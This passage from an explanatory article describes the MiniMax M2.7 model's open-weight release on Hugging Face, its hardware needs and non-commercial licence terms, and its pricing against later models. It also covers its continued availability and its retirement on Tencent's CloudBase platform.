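For the first few weeks, people could use M2.7 only through a service. VentureBeat thought this would make the model hard to sell to Western companies in regulated industries, since they couldn't run it on their own computers.

The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 11 April, 24 days after launch, according to NVIDIA (2026). In a discussion on Hugging Face, Ryan Lee of MiniMax wrote that there had been "real internal disagreement" over whether to open the model, and that he had pushed hard to do so.

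The model page on Hugging Face recommends running the weights with SGLang, vLLM or Transformers. SGLang and vLLM can run as servers that accept requests in the OpenAI format, so an agent team built for MiniMax's API needs few changes to run locally. The main obstacle is hardware. At one byte per parameter, the model needs about 230 gigabytes of memory, not counting the agents' histories. Compressing it to half a byte per parameter reduces this to about 115 gigabytes, which is still far more than an ordinary graphics card has.

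### What the licence allows

M2.7's licence, the *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026* (full text in ScanCode LicenseDB), prohibits any commercial use without prior written permission from MiniMax. Anyone who gets permission must also display "Built with MiniMax M2.7".

Some pages, including NVIDIA's, call the M2.7 licence a "Modified MIT License". The name is misleading because the MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell software, while this one forbids commercial use. The confusion probably began with MiniMax. ScanCode LicenseDB's *MiniMax MIT Variant 2025* records that an earlier version of the M2.7 repository carried the ordinary MIT text for its code, and the final licence grants non-commercial users "MIT-style" terms. Lee agreed that "modified MIT" had been a poor description and said he had changed it.

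The licence defines commercial use as any use "primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation". This includes selling a service that relies on the model and using a fine-tuned version for business. After complaints, MiniMax added a clause listing free uses. People may run the model themselves for personal purposes, including coding and building agents, and academic and non-profit organizations may use it for non-commercial research or education.

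A student could therefore run the dinner team at home for free, and a university could test M2.7 alone and in a team. A company that sells dinner plans made by the team would need permission. It is less clear whether a freelancer would need permission to run M2.7 at home to write code for a client. The new clause allows self-hosted coding as personal use, but the freelancer's main purpose is to get paid.

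Users on Hugging Face also worried that the licence might restrict the use of code that M2.7 writes. One gave the example of a hobbyist who uses the model to fix a bug in Linux, which thousands of companies then run. This reading may be too strict, since the licence doesn't mention the model's output, but the licence doesn't rule it out.

Some uses are prohibited for everyone, including helping with any military purpose, so Lee wasn't quite right when he wrote that personal use came with "no strings attached". He also wrote that businesses should contact MiniMax first but wouldn't necessarily have to pay.

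Lee's reason for restricting commercial use was that other companies had offered badly compressed or wrongly configured copies of MiniMax's models, and users had blamed MiniMax for the results. Several people replied that MiniMax could let anyone host the model and use its trademark to keep the name off bad copies. That would have solved the problem Lee described without stopping small companies from using the model internally. It wouldn't have stopped competitors from selling access to a good copy, which may also have concerned MiniMax.

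### Whether M2.7 is still available

MiniMax's API still offered M2.7 after M3 came out. The later price list has M2.7 in the main table and labels M2.5 and older models "legacy". The list predates M4's release, but MiniMax doesn't appear to have announced an end date for M2.7 since then.

MiniMax no longer promotes M2.7. The menu on its website lists the language models M4, M3.1 Flash and M3, and MiniMax has rewritten its guide to tool use and interleaved thinking for M3.1 Flash.

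Developers also have little financial reason to choose M2.7 now, because M3 costs the same per token for inputs of up to 512,000 tokens. For M4, MiniMax charges developers outside China $0.80 per million input tokens, $3.10 per million output tokens and $0.05 per million tokens of stored input that the model rereads. With the same token counts, the four-agent task would cost about 35 cents on M4, compared with 22 cents on M2.7.

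Other companies have begun to drop M2.7. Tencent's CloudBase, a platform for app developers, retired it on 18 November, according to its *Deprecated Models List*. Customers who had already enabled M2.7 and still request it now get M3 instead. A researcher testing an agent team there could easily report M3's results as M2.7's. This substitution can't happen with downloaded weights.
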